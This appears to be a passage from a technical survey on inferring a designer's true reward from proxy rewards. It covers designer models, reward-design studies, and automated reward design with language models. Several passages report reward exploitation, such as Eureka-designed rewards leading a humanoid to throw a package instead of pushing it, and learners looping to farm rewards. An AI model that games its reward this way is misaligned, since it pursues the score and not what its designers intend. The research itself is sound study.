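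Suppose the engineer's robot gets lost on grass. It calculates that the grass route will take 4 steps, but it wanders and takes 10 steps, 9 of them on grass. An engineer who wants only speed now gets −10 if she writes S and −6 if she writes G. She writes G to keep the robot off the lawn, although she doesn't mind it driving on it.

| Robot the designer expects (training world, β = 1) | Posterior of S after G | Posterior of G | Posterior of GL |
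|---|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Slightly erratic | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Gets lost on grass | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the designer expects the robot to get lost, her penalty for grass is almost no evidence that she minds grass, because all three engineers want to keep the robot off it, so the posterior goes back to the prior.

The mistake does harm when somebody repairs the robot. Suppose the observer is initially 80% sure that the engineer cares only about speed, with the rest split evenly between G and GL. If he wrongly thinks she expected a perfect planner, her proxy lowers that probability to 46%, and the repaired robot keeps taking the dirt route. If he knows that she expected it to get lost, the probability stays at 80% and the robot takes the grass route. If she does want only speed, his mistake loses her 2 units per trip.

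Her belief about the robot is what matters here, whether or not it is true. If she wrongly thinks the robot gets lost on grass, G is a mistake, but she is as likely to write it as if she were right, so the posterior is the same. An observer who isn't sure what she believed can average over robot models, as he did over anticipated situations. With equal priors and a 50% chance that she expected the robot to get lost, the posterior of S is 0.23.

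People also use rewards as aids with each other. Wu and colleagues describe a teacher whose students would cram the night before the final exam if their grade depended only on it. She also counts homework and attendance so that they study regularly. Someone who read her grading policy as a list of what she values would conclude that she cares about attendance for its own sake.

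## The designer who works by trial and error

An engineer who isn't sure how her robot will behave under a reward can run the robot and find out. She writes a proxy, watches the result, revises the proxy, and stops when the behaviour looks good enough. She has therefore compared only the proxies she tried, whereas the models described so far assume she can compare all the available proxies before choosing one.

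Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describes the process as a loop. The designer writes a candidate problem, including its reward, picks a learning algorithm to test it with, and trains a policy. If the policy isn't right, the designer changes the problem, usually the reward, and repeats. Researchers behind eight papers on autonomous driving told Knox how they had designed their rewards, and they had used this loop for all eight. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more structured procedure but agree that experts still commonly work by trial and error.

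### Satisficing, best-of-K and local search

To model this process, the observer has to assume how the designer generates her attempts and which one she keeps. Here q(r̃) is the probability that any given attempt is the proxy r̃.

A satisficer makes attempts until one is good enough. Suppose she accepts any behaviour whose true reward is within c of the best available, and let A_r be the set of proxies that meet this standard when her true reward is r. Then

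$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \frac{q(\tilde r)}{\sum_{\tilde r' \in A_r} q(\tilde r')} \text{ if } \tilde r \in A_r, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In the route example, let each attempt be S, G or GL with equal probability, and let c be 3. An engineer who wants S accepts all three proxies, because she loses only 2 units on the dirt route, so she writes G with probability 1/3. An engineer who wants G or GL rejects S, which would lose her 4 units, and writes G with probability 1/2. If the engineer writes G, the posterior is therefore 0.25 for S and 0.375 each for G and GL. Any c from 2 up to 4 gives the same posterior. With a smaller c, the posterior probability of S is zero, and with a larger c, it equals the prior.

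In best-of-K selection, the designer has a budget instead of a standard. She makes K attempts and keeps the best, choosing at random among equals. Let F be the chance that a single attempt does no better than r̃ by her true reward, and F⁻ the chance that it does strictly worse. Then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \frac{q(\tilde r)}{F - F^-}\left(F^K - (F^-)^K\right)$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the best of her K attempts does exactly as well as r̃, and the fraction is r̃'s share of that probability among all the proxies that do equally well.

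With three random attempts, an engineer who wants S ends up with a dirt-route proxy only if none of the three is S, which has probability 8/27. Half the time that proxy is G, so she writes G with probability 4/27. An engineer who wants G or GL writes S only if all three attempts are S, so she writes G with probability 13/27. If the engineer writes G, the posterior probability that she wants S is 4/30, and the probabilities that she wants G or GL are 13/30 each.

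| Attempts (K) | Posterior of S after G | Posterior of G | Posterior of GL | β that gives the same posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.4 |

K plays much the same role as β. When the menu is large and has no ties, the formula is approximately proportional to q(r̃) × exp((K − 1) log F). This is a Boltzmann formula in which K − 1 replaces β and log F replaces the true reward. Unlike the true reward, log F depends only on the proxy's rank.

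A best-of-K designer's choice depends only on how the rewards rank, so the size of a mistake makes no difference. If the engineer's true penalty for grass were 20 per cell instead of 2, writing S would lose her 58 units instead of 4. A Boltzmann designer with β = 1 would then almost never write it, but a best-of-three designer would still write it 1 time in 27, whenever nothing better occurred to her. The units of the reward don't matter either. An observer can count K from a log of her training runs, but has to estimate β.

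In local search, the designer starts from some proxy, changes one weight at a time, and keeps a change only if the behaviour improves. Her likelihood depends on where she starts:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \sum_{\tilde r_0} P(\tilde r_0)\,P(\text{search from } \tilde r_0 \text{ ends at } \tilde r \mid r)$$

In the route example's menu, G is one change away from both S and GL, but S and GL are two changes apart. An engineer who wants the robot to avoid lava and starts from S moves to G and stays there, because adding the lava penalty changes nothing she can see. An engineer who wants only speed can get stuck at GL if she starts there, perhaps because she copied it from an earlier project. Dropping the lava penalty still leaves the robot on the dirt route, so she sees no improvement.

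If all three starting points are equally likely, observing G gives a posterior of 0 for S and 0.5 each for G and GL, while observing GL gives 1/3 for each of the three. A designer who starts at GL always stays there, so observing GL reveals only where she started. An observer who knows she searched locally can draw different conclusions from G and GL, which a Boltzmann observer has to treat as the same evidence here.

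### Revisions as evidence

An observer who can see her earlier drafts has more to go on. Let a_r(r̃) be the chance that she stops after seeing what r̃ does, and m_r(r̃′ | r̃) the chance that she changes r̃ to r̃′ if she doesn't stop. The probability of a whole sequence of drafts is then

$$P(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_n \mid r) = P(\tilde r_1)\left[\prod_{t=1}^{n-1}\bigl(1-a_r(\tilde r_t)\bigr)\,m_r(\tilde r_{t+1}\mid \tilde r_t)\right]a_r(\tilde r_n)$$

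If the observer sees only the final proxy, he adds this up over every sequence that ends in it.

Suppose the engineer starts with S and adds a term only after the robot does something she dislikes. The one exception is that, after reaching G, she adds a lava penalty unprompted with probability 0.2 if she cares about lava and 0.02 if she doesn't.

| She wants | Stops at S | Stops at G | Stops at GL |
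|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| GL | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The posterior probability of GL is 0.80 / 1.78 = 0.45 if she writes G and 0.20 / 0.22 = 0.91 if she writes GL. For the Boltzmann designer at β = 1, it was 0.45 in both cases. The lava penalty has no effect in the training world, so she can't have added it in response to a failure there. The most likely explanation is that she was thinking about lava.

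The two probabilities are invented, and the second result depends on their ratio. If engineers who don't care about lava add the penalty 10% of the time, perhaps out of tidiness, the posterior of GL after observing GL as the proxy falls to 0.67. The first result depends on how reliably engineers who do care add the penalty. If they added it more than about 76% of the time, a proxy without it would push the posterior of GL below 0.2, and the robot would cross the lava.

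When the designer added a term also matters. Suppose 30% of engineers start from a company template identical to GL, whatever they want. Those who want only speed strip it down to S, and the rest leave it alone. An observer who sees only the final GL now assigns GL a posterior of 0.58. An observer who also reads the log lowers this to 0.50 if the lava penalty was in the first draft, because the template put it there, and raises it to 0.91 if the designer added the penalty last.

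### Revision as a sequence of observations

He and Dragan built a method around the designer's revisions. Whenever she meets an environment where her proxy fails, she adds that environment to the set she designs for and writes a new proxy. The robot treats each proxy as one more observation of the true reward:

$$P_{i+1}(r) \propto P_i(r)\,P(\tilde r_i \mid r, \mathcal{M}_i)$$

Here 𝓜ᵢ is the set of environments for the i-th proxy, and the last factor is the Boltzmann formula with rewards summed over those environments. In the joint version of the method, each new proxy has to work in every environment so far, while in the independent version it has to work only in the newest one.

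If future revisions are evidence, the robot can influence which evidence it gets. The method proposes the environment it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. Suppose the engineer has written G for the training world. The reward she writes for the lava world could distinguish G from GL, but the reward she writes for another lawn could not. If she then writes GL for both the training and lava worlds, the joint update at β = 1 raises the posterior of GL from 0.45 to 0.89. If she keeps G, it falls to 0.0004.

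He and Dragan forecast the designer's next proxy by assuming that she will write her true reward exactly. This assumption simplifies the calculation and worked well in their tests. Their method therefore uses the literal designer model to choose its questions and the Boltzmann designer model to interpret the answers.

They also assume that each proxy is independent of the earlier ones, given the true reward and the environments. A designer who edits her last proxy instead of starting afresh breaks this assumption. Suppose the engineer writes G for the training world, then sees a second lawn with the same route values and keeps G. The first choice favours G over S by 4.7 to 1. The second choice covers both lawns and favours G by 28 to 1, so the joint update multiplies the two and gives 132 to 1. But if she made one decision and then only checked that it still worked, the right figure is 28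 to 1.

Treating the designer's choices as independent causes a worse error if the observer includes discarded drafts. Suppose the log for the training world shows S and then G. Two independent Boltzmann choices at β = 1 would give S a posterior of 0.90, because a designer who wants G would hardly ever write S. The robot would then take the lava route. Yet the engineer abandoned S after watching the robot cross the grass, which suggests she doesn't want S. The product of the two likelihoods would be the same if she had gone from G to S, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. He and Dragan avoid this problem by counting only the proxies the designer settled on for each set of environments.

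The formula also leaves out the evidence about the true reward that comes from the old proxy's failure in a new environment, which is why designers working without assistance add that environment to the set. With assistance, the program picks the environment using information it already has, so its choice adds no evidence.

He and Dragan first tested the method on simulated designers in the lane-merging task, where the reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed, control effort and distance from other cars. They fixed one true reward and compared their method with two others, one that proposed random environments and one that proposed the environments with the most closely packed obstacles and vehicles. They started from six different environments, and their method led to lower regret than either alternative and than simply following the designer's latest proxy (p < 0.05). Some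 of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward made the car crash.

The simulated designer drew each proxy using only the true reward and the current environments, so the independence assumption held by construction. The test shows what the method can do if designers behave this way, but it doesn't show whether real designers do.

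In the study with 14 robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, the true reward was unknown. The experts had 10 minutes to get used to the features and then designed rewards over four rounds, which made 36 reward designs across three methods and three random seeds. In new environments, the car broke the seven driving rules least often when it used rewards from He and Dragan's method. The experts also rated the car's behaviour as worse in the environments this method proposed than in those chosen for difficulty, which tended to be repetitive and had probably already been dealt with by earlier designs. The study supports showing designers well-chosen environments. It provides little evidence about the independence assumption, because He and Dragan didn't compare the update with one that allows for dependence between revisions.

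### What experts do

Booth and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how people design rewards by trial and error. They asked whether designers overfit reward functions to the learning setup they test with. A reward function is overfitted if some alternative does worse in that setup but better across the wider range of setups.

They first tested whether this can happen, using the Hungry-Thirsty world with 200-step episodes and the number of fed steps as the true score. They trained Q-learning agents with each of 5,196 reward functions of the kind Singh and colleagues searched. Then they changed either the learning rate or the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

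The best rewards in one setup were seldom the best in another. For example, one reward function gave −1 in every state except when the agent was fed and not thirsty, where it gave 0.1. Agents trained on it were fed for a total of about 94,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12 when comparing how rewards ranked in different setups.

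Booth and colleagues then compared Q-learning with three deep learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions that people had written. Only one of the six pairs of algorithms showed more than a weak correlation, at 0.25. The most extreme differences shrink with repeated runs. One reward function averaged 232,055 fed steps with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a large gap.

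These results mean that an observer needs a more accurate model of the robot. A trial-and-error designer judges a proxy by what her own learner did with it. If the observer scores proxies with a perfect planner, or even with the same learner at another discount factor, his ranking of the options she rejected may be nearly unrelated to hers.

The study of 30 experts examined whether people actually overfit. Most of the experts were doctoral students, and all had researched, used or taken a course on reinforcement learning. In a one-hour session, they chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the Hungry-Thirsty task, thinking aloud as they worked. The first 12 used a 6-by-6 grid, and the rest used a 4-by-4 grid because the larger one had proved difficult. Everyone had to train at least three agents, and those whose final agent ranked in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

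| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Tried at least two reward functions | 93% (4.1 different ones on average) |
| Added hints beyond the task's own score | 97% |
| Final reward valid with food and water in adjacent corners | 83% |
| Final reward valid with food and water in opposite corners | 47% |
| Overfitted the reward | 68% (15 of 22) |
| Judged rewards by how good each state was | 83% |
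| Mentioned that rewards add up over time | 30% |

The 22 experts in the overfitting figure had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layout. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each expert had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted an expert as overfitting if any discarded reward beat the final one by more than 20,000 fed steps with any of the three. One expert discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000. But this criterion doesn't require the final reward to have done better in the expert's own setup, so it also counts experts who simply picked the wrong reward. The result shows that experts often didn't submit the best reward they had tried, but it is weaker evidence about why.

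The experts typically kept editing after writing a reward that encoded the task, which a satisficer wouldn't do. Best-of-K, with K around 4, fits them better. In the route example, the best of four random attempts gives S a posterior of 0.09 after G, close to the 0.10 for a Boltzmann designer with β = 1. However, the bonus and the three-agent minimum both encouraged people to keep going, and an engineer with a deadline may stop sooner.

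Half of the experts pointed out a perceived error at least once before changing a reward, which supports the idea that failures prompt revisions. Others picked values more or less arbitrarily. Nearly all the experts added hints that the task didn't need, since every available algorithm could learn from the plain score. Idle-looking terms may therefore be common, and some may be there to help learning rather than to express what the designer wants. Nobody has measured how often designers add such terms when they care about the matter and when they don't, so the ratio of 0.2 to 0.02 remains a guess.

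The experts' habit of rating states explains many of the invalid rewards. One expert gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy for that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Another expert remarked that rewarding this state was a mistake, because the agent would collect the reward at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for it.

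This suggests a designer who drafts by rating states and selects by watching behaviour. Her attempts are not random, so q depends on what she wants. Suppose each attempt is her true reward half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. If she keeps the best of three attempts and her proxy is G, the posterior is 0.06 for S, 0.63 for G and 0.31 for GL, instead of the 0.13, 0.43 and 0.43 that random attempts give. Selection cannot change the 2-to-1 ratio at which she drafts G and GL, however large K is, because they produce the same behaviour. All the information her proxy gives about lava therefore comes from the drafting.

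A designer who works by trial and error also won't correct flaws in the reward that the trained agent's behavior never reveals. Knox compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of nine published driving rewards that allow the comparison, seven give a higher total to the car that crashes. Taken literally, these seven rewards imply that their designers prefer crashing to staying parked. A designer who only watched trained cars and adjusted the reward until they drove acceptably might never have compared those two outcomes.

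### Programs that propose and select rewards

Language models can now automate much of this loop. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the program keeps the reward function whose policy scores best on the task. The language model then revises that function using statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training.

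A score based on success alone doesn't distinguish good ways of succeeding from bad ones. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report that Eureka's rewards led a simulated humanoid to throw a package to its destination instead of pushing it as instructed. Their own program, RDA, breaks the instruction into subtasks, uses a model that can interpret images to rate videos of the trained robot on each subtask, and keeps the reward with the highest average rating.

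One of the program's revisions resembles the engineer's. The humanoid was delivering the package by leaning on it with its torso. The image model rated the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5, and the program then rewrote the code so that forward motion earned reward only while both hands touched the package. Over the whole search, another model's rating of the robot's alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the robot had reached full success early on. An observer who knew only the success rate would see no purpose in the new condition, but could explain it if he knew that the program also scored hand contact.

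RDA also shows the effect of K. On two tasks, Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates per round.

| Candidates per round | Alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

More candidates per round also meant more candidates in total. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the October 2026 benchmark, separates the two by fixing the total. When Eureka was limited to 16 candidates in total, trying them all at once or one after another made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback between rounds helped. The relevant K is therefore closer to the total number of attempts than to the number per round.

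The benchmark puts 14 published methods into a common loop. A language model writes rewards as code, the program checks that the code runs, a learner trains a policy on each reward, an evaluation scores the policies, and a selection rule decides what to carry forward. Eureka and RDA are greedy, keeping only the highest scorer, while other methods keep a population of candidates. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns. *A Bird's-Eye View* attributes this to most rewards being weighted sums, so that later rounds mainly retune the coefficients and seldom change the structure.

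The revisions did not bring the rewards closer to the ones that came with the tasks. The benchmark measures this with EPIC, a distance that ignores differences which leave the best policy unchanged. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten tabletop tasks, the distance started at about 0.2 to 0.3, and for every method it rose slightly over five rounds. It fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose significantly in 10. The task's own reward is only somebody's earlier proxy, so the distance doesn't directly measure how far a reward is from what people want. But the results don't support the idea that the last version of a reward is the most literal statement of the goal.

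High scores did not guarantee the intended behaviour. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. But the raters gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings on these tasks, so low-scoring policies looked unnatural too. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand are clearer evidence against the score. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies.

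### What greedy selection implies for the likelihood

The benchmark doesn't derive a designer model from its selection rules, so the steps here are analysis and not one of its findings. When a program selects the reward, the person's true reward r affects the result only through what she gives the program, namely a task description d and a score s. If she does not intervene during the search,

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \sum_{d,s} P(d, s \mid r)\,P(\tilde r \mid d, s)$$

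The second factor describes the program. For a greedy program, it is close to the best-of-K formula, with the language model's distribution over drafts as q and the score s in place of the true reward. Only the first factor, which describes the person, carries information about what she wants. An observer who already knows the description and the score therefore learns nothing more about her from the finished code. If the program writes GL when G would have scored the same, the lava penalty reflects which drafts the language model tends to produce, whereas for a human designer the same penalty raised the posterior of GL to 0.91.

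If the observer knows only the code, a large K can make him overconfident. Eight candidates in each of five rounds make 40 attempts. If these were independent random draws from the menu in the route example, and the score matched the engineer's true reward, the posterior of S after seeing G would be about 1 in 22 million. But if an engineer who wants only speed has a 10% chance of giving the program a score that penalises grass, perhaps because she copied it from another task, the posterior of S is about 0.05, and further search cannot lower it. More search makes the proxy better evidence about the score, but the score may still be poor evidence about her true reward.

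Best-of-K also assumes that the evaluation can rank the best candidates. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, the image model rated poor policies about as accurately as humans did, measured against the benchmark score, but its average error nearly doubled for good policies, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that relies on such ratings can reject poor policies but chooses almost at random among good ones, so the satisficing formula may describe it better.

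The person usually also decides whether to use the result. If she watches the trained robot and releases it, she has accepted its behaviour in the situations she saw. The observer can treat that choice as a satisficer's decision about a single proxy. In the training world, where G and GL look the same, the observer learns nothing more about lava from her approval.

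## The designer who writes a reward to inform

The designers described so far choose a proxy because of the behaviour it causes. An engineer might instead write GL to tell anyone who reads the reward that lava is bad, even though the penalty changes nothing in the training world.

A descriptive designer tries to write down her true reward, whether or not each term affects the robot. Suppose she gets it right 80% of the time and writes each of the other two functions 10% of the time. If she writes G, the posterior is 0.80 for G and 0.10 each for S and GL. The robot takes the lava route, because 0.10 is below the threshold of 0.2. She differs from the literal designer only in that she makes mistakes, so GL keeps some probability, which later evidence could raise.

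A pedagogic designer writes the reward that will lead a particular reader to the right conclusion. This is usually the true reward, but she may exaggerate the penalty for a danger if she expects the reader to underestimate it.

### Speakers and listeners

The usual model of informative choice comes from the study of language. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give the example of Alice telling Bob that she ate some of the cookies. Her sentence would be true even if she had eaten them all, but Bob concludes that she left a few, because otherwise she would have said "all".

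The model, known as the Rational Speech Acts framework, has three levels. A literal listener rules out only what would make the words false. A speaker chooses words for what the literal listener will conclude from them. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to work out what the speaker probably meant. With proxies in place of words, the three levels are

$$P_{\text{lit}}(r \mid \tilde r) \propto [\tilde r \text{ is true of } r]\,P(r)$$

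$$P_{\text{speaker}}(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\left(\beta \ln P_{\text{lit}}(r \mid \tilde r)\right)$$

$$P_{\text{prag}}(r \mid \tilde r) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(\tilde r \mid r)\,P(r)$$

The square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The second line is the Boltzmann formula with the score changed from how well the robot would behave to how strongly the literal listener would believe the truth.

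Suppose β = 1 and Bob initially thinks Alice is equally likely to have eaten only some of the cookies or all of them. If she ate them all, she says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. If she ate only some, "some" is the only true option, so she says that. When Bob hears "some", he therefore thinks there is a 3/4 probability that she ate only some.

In the route example, the observer has to decide what a proxy literally means. Suppose including a penalty means that the designer minds that thing, and omitting one means nothing. S is then true of all three designers, G is true of those who want G or GL, and GL is true only of the one who wants GL. At β = 1, a designer who wants G writes it with probability 0.60, and one who wants GL writes G with probability 0.27. The posterior after G is 0.69 for G and 0.31 for GL. If the observer assumes β = 3, the probability of GL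 falls to 0.12 and the robot crosses the lava. The observer reasons, as Bob does, that the designer could have mentioned lava but mentioned only grass.

### Is a designer like a speaker?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call inverse reward design a model of "pragmatic reward interpretation" and describe the speaker in pragmatic models of language as directly analogous to the designer. Both kinds of model have the same three levels. The robot that optimises the proxy as written is the literal listener, the designer chooses a proxy with that robot in mind, and the observer infers the intended reward from her choice. In both, the inference depends on what else the speaker or designer could have chosen.

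The comparison fails because a speaker and a Boltzmann designer have different goals. A speaker wants the listener to believe the truth, so if she minds lava, GL is a better choice than G. The Boltzmann designer wants good behaviour in the training environment, where G and GL are equally good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate pragmatics with the sentence "some of the apples are red", which suggests that not all of them are. An observer who read G this way would conclude that lava is fine, the conclusion their method is meant to avoid.

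A speaker also knows that someone will interpret her words, whereas an engineer may expect only that an optimiser will maximise the reward she writes. Jeon and colleagues distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information they leak, but their formula scores both kinds of choice by the robot behaviour each one stands for.

A shorter paper from the same group as *How to talk so AI will learn*, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), connects the two aims. Its speaker chooses words to maximise the listener's rewards. She can see the situation the listener is in now, but not the ones that will follow. If the listener will make H decisions, her score for an utterance is

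$$U = U_{\text{present}} + (H-1)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

where U_future is an average over the situations that might come up. At H = 1, this is the objective in inverse reward design. As H grows, the speaker does better by giving information that is useful in many situations, so a designer who cares only about behaviour can end up informing.

In the route example, suppose H = 2 and the engineer expects the second world to come next. Her score is then the total over both worlds, and the posterior of GL after G is 0.0003, the same as for the designer who had both worlds in mind. *How to talk so AI will learn* divides the score by H, which raises the posterior to 0.02.

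### When an omission is evidence

Leaving lava out of a description is evidence against GL only if the designer meant the description to be complete. Suppose she describes her reward honestly but lists only what comes up in conversation. If she wants GL, she writes GL 45% of the time, G 45% of the time and S by mistake 10% of the time.

| Designer | Chance of writing G if she wants S, G, GL | Posterior of S | Posterior of G | Posterior of GL | Route in the second world |
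|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, meant to be complete | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Lava route |
| Descriptive, often leaves lava out | 0.10, 0.80, 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.33 | Detour |
| Boltzmann (training world, β = 1) | 0.107, 0.495, 0.495 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Detour |
| Even mixture of complete and Boltzmann | 0.30 for GL, 0.65 for G, 0.10 for S | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.28 | Detour |

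If the designer often leaves lava out, its omission favours G over GL by less than 2 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for the complete describer. But if she does write the lava penalty, the posterior probability of GL is still 0.69. An observer can therefore rely on the terms she includes but can infer little from the ones she omits. If the robot isn't sure which kind of describer she is, it crosses the lava only once the probability that she meant to be complete exceeds about 64%.

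The last row describes an observer who can't tell whether the designer wrote G to describe her wishes or to produce good behaviour. He sends the robot around the lava unless he is at least 73% sure that she was giving a complete description. Seeing G hardly helps him tell which she was doing, because, averaged over the three true rewards, the descriptive designer writes G 33% of the time and the Boltzmann designer 37%. A comment in the code saying that the list of hazards is complete would help much more.

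### People who teach with rewards

People often seem to use rewards to send messages. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked participants to train a virtual dog to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. If the owner gives the dog a biscuit for each step towards the house and nothing for a step back, a dog that understands the biscuits as approval walks home, but a dog that wants as many biscuits as possible walks back and forth forever. Ho and colleagues call a loop that yields net reward a positive reward cycle, and they used it to tell whether people intend rewards as signals or as incentives.

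In the first experiment, 39 people responded to 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). Of them, 36 created at least one positive reward cycle. One six-step loop through the garden earned the dog 1.20 on average. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could use only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and the other half could use only praise and scolding. The two groups created positive cycles about equally often (36 and 35 out of 40).

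Responding to single moves by unfamiliar dogs is an unusual way to teach, so in the next experiments each person trained one dog that improved on a fixed schedule. After two days of perfect behaviour, the same loop still earned 0.67 on average. After seven, it earned 0.19, which was not significantly above zero. People reduced their rewards over time but still rewarded the intermediate steps.

Three further studies, with 180 people each, used learners that responded to the feedback. Some learners maximised reward, and others inferred which actions the teacher approved of. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the inferring learners into the house. The reward-maximising learners exploited the rewards along the way. In the first of these studies, Ho and colleagues found no sign that teachers reduced the exploited rewards, and learners that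 planned ahead received slightly larger ones. A simulated teacher that used rewards as incentives succeeded with every kind of learner, so the task was teachable.

An observer who assumed that these teachers chose rewards for the behaviour the rewards cause would conclude that the teachers wanted a dog that paces back and forth. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found a similar attitude to being punished, in that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

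But positive reward cycles could also come from poor foresight. Even among the experts whom Booth and colleagues studied, most never mentioned that rewards add up over time. In the first dog experiment, 15 people signalled which actions were correct, while 16 rewarded any step onto an acceptable tile, much as Booth's experts rated states. Simple lack of foresight is less likely when people persist after watching a dog exploit the rewards, though they may see the looping without understanding its cause. Either way, these people did not choose rewards by predicting what a reward maximiser would do. They were also laypeople reacting to one move at a time, whereas an engineer writing a whole reward function may think further ahead.

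### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers and colleagues studied messages that are closer to written rewards. Their participants played guides who helped tourists choose mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction, which named one of nine mushrooms to pick, or a description, which gave the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". A description is like a single weight in a reward function.

The researchers recruited 119 people to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 messages. Each tourist was about to visit one patch the guide could see and zero, one or three patches she couldn't. Guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit others too, as the model predicts. Of the 99 guides, 96 used both instructions and descriptions.

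Sumers and colleagues then compared how well different listeners would choose in new patches. A listener who took the messages at face value earned 0.79 on average. Listeners who assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 with H = 1 and 0.91 with H = 4. A listener who knew the true horizon earned 0.93, and one who inferred the horizon from the message earned 0.94. This last listener generalises less from an instruction, because an instruction suggests that the speaker has only the visible patch in mind.

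The guides were also more truthful than the model predicts. If spots are worth +1, telling a tourist that they are worth +2 can make him more likely to pick the best mushroom available. A designer who cares only about behaviour would exaggerate, for the same reason as one who expects an erratic robot, but guides regularly chose the true value. This is the best evidence here for a descriptive designer, though it is limited because a guide who knows that spots are worth +1 can report that number, while a real designer has to work out her weights from an intuition.

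### Mistaking a doer for a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, even if people sometimes teach, a robot takes a greater risk by assuming that they do than by assuming that they don't. They call a person literal if she pursues her goal with some noise, and pedagogic if she chooses actions to teach a robot that assumes she is literal. Their literal human therefore corresponds to the Boltzmann designer, not the literal designer.

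In their example, a robot knows that pavement is allowed and wants to learn whether grass is. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on grass or pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with equal priors and sees someone keep to the pavement. It gives a probability of 2/3 to grass being forbidden if it assumes she is literal, and a probability of 1 if it assumes she is teaching. If she was only walking home, that certainty is unjustified, because she had a 50% chance of keeping to the pavement even if grass was allowed.

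Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for any game in which the person and the robot share the same payoff U. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic human, and R₀ and R₁ for the robots that assume each. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal human, and the last because R₁ is the best response to a teacher. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with R₀ as a literal human does. Assuming a teacher when the human is literal therefore gives the lowest payoff of the four.

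The ranking orders the payoffs but doesn't show how much each mistake loses. Suppose the four payoffs, in the same order, are 0.9, 1, 1 and 10. Treating a teacher as literal then loses 9, while treating a literal person as a teacher loses only 0.1. The proof supports assuming a literal human if the goal is the best guaranteed payoff. If the goal is the best average payoff, the better assumption depends on how common teachers are and how much each mistake loses.

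To see what happens with people, Milli and Dragan reanalysed demonstrations from 60 participants that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had collected for *Showing versus doing*. Participants moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points. Ho and colleagues asked participants in one condition simply to score points, and told those in the other that a learner would watch and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robots had to infer which colours were safe.

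As the theory predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, it did slightly worse than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers with this much variation, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%. That was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

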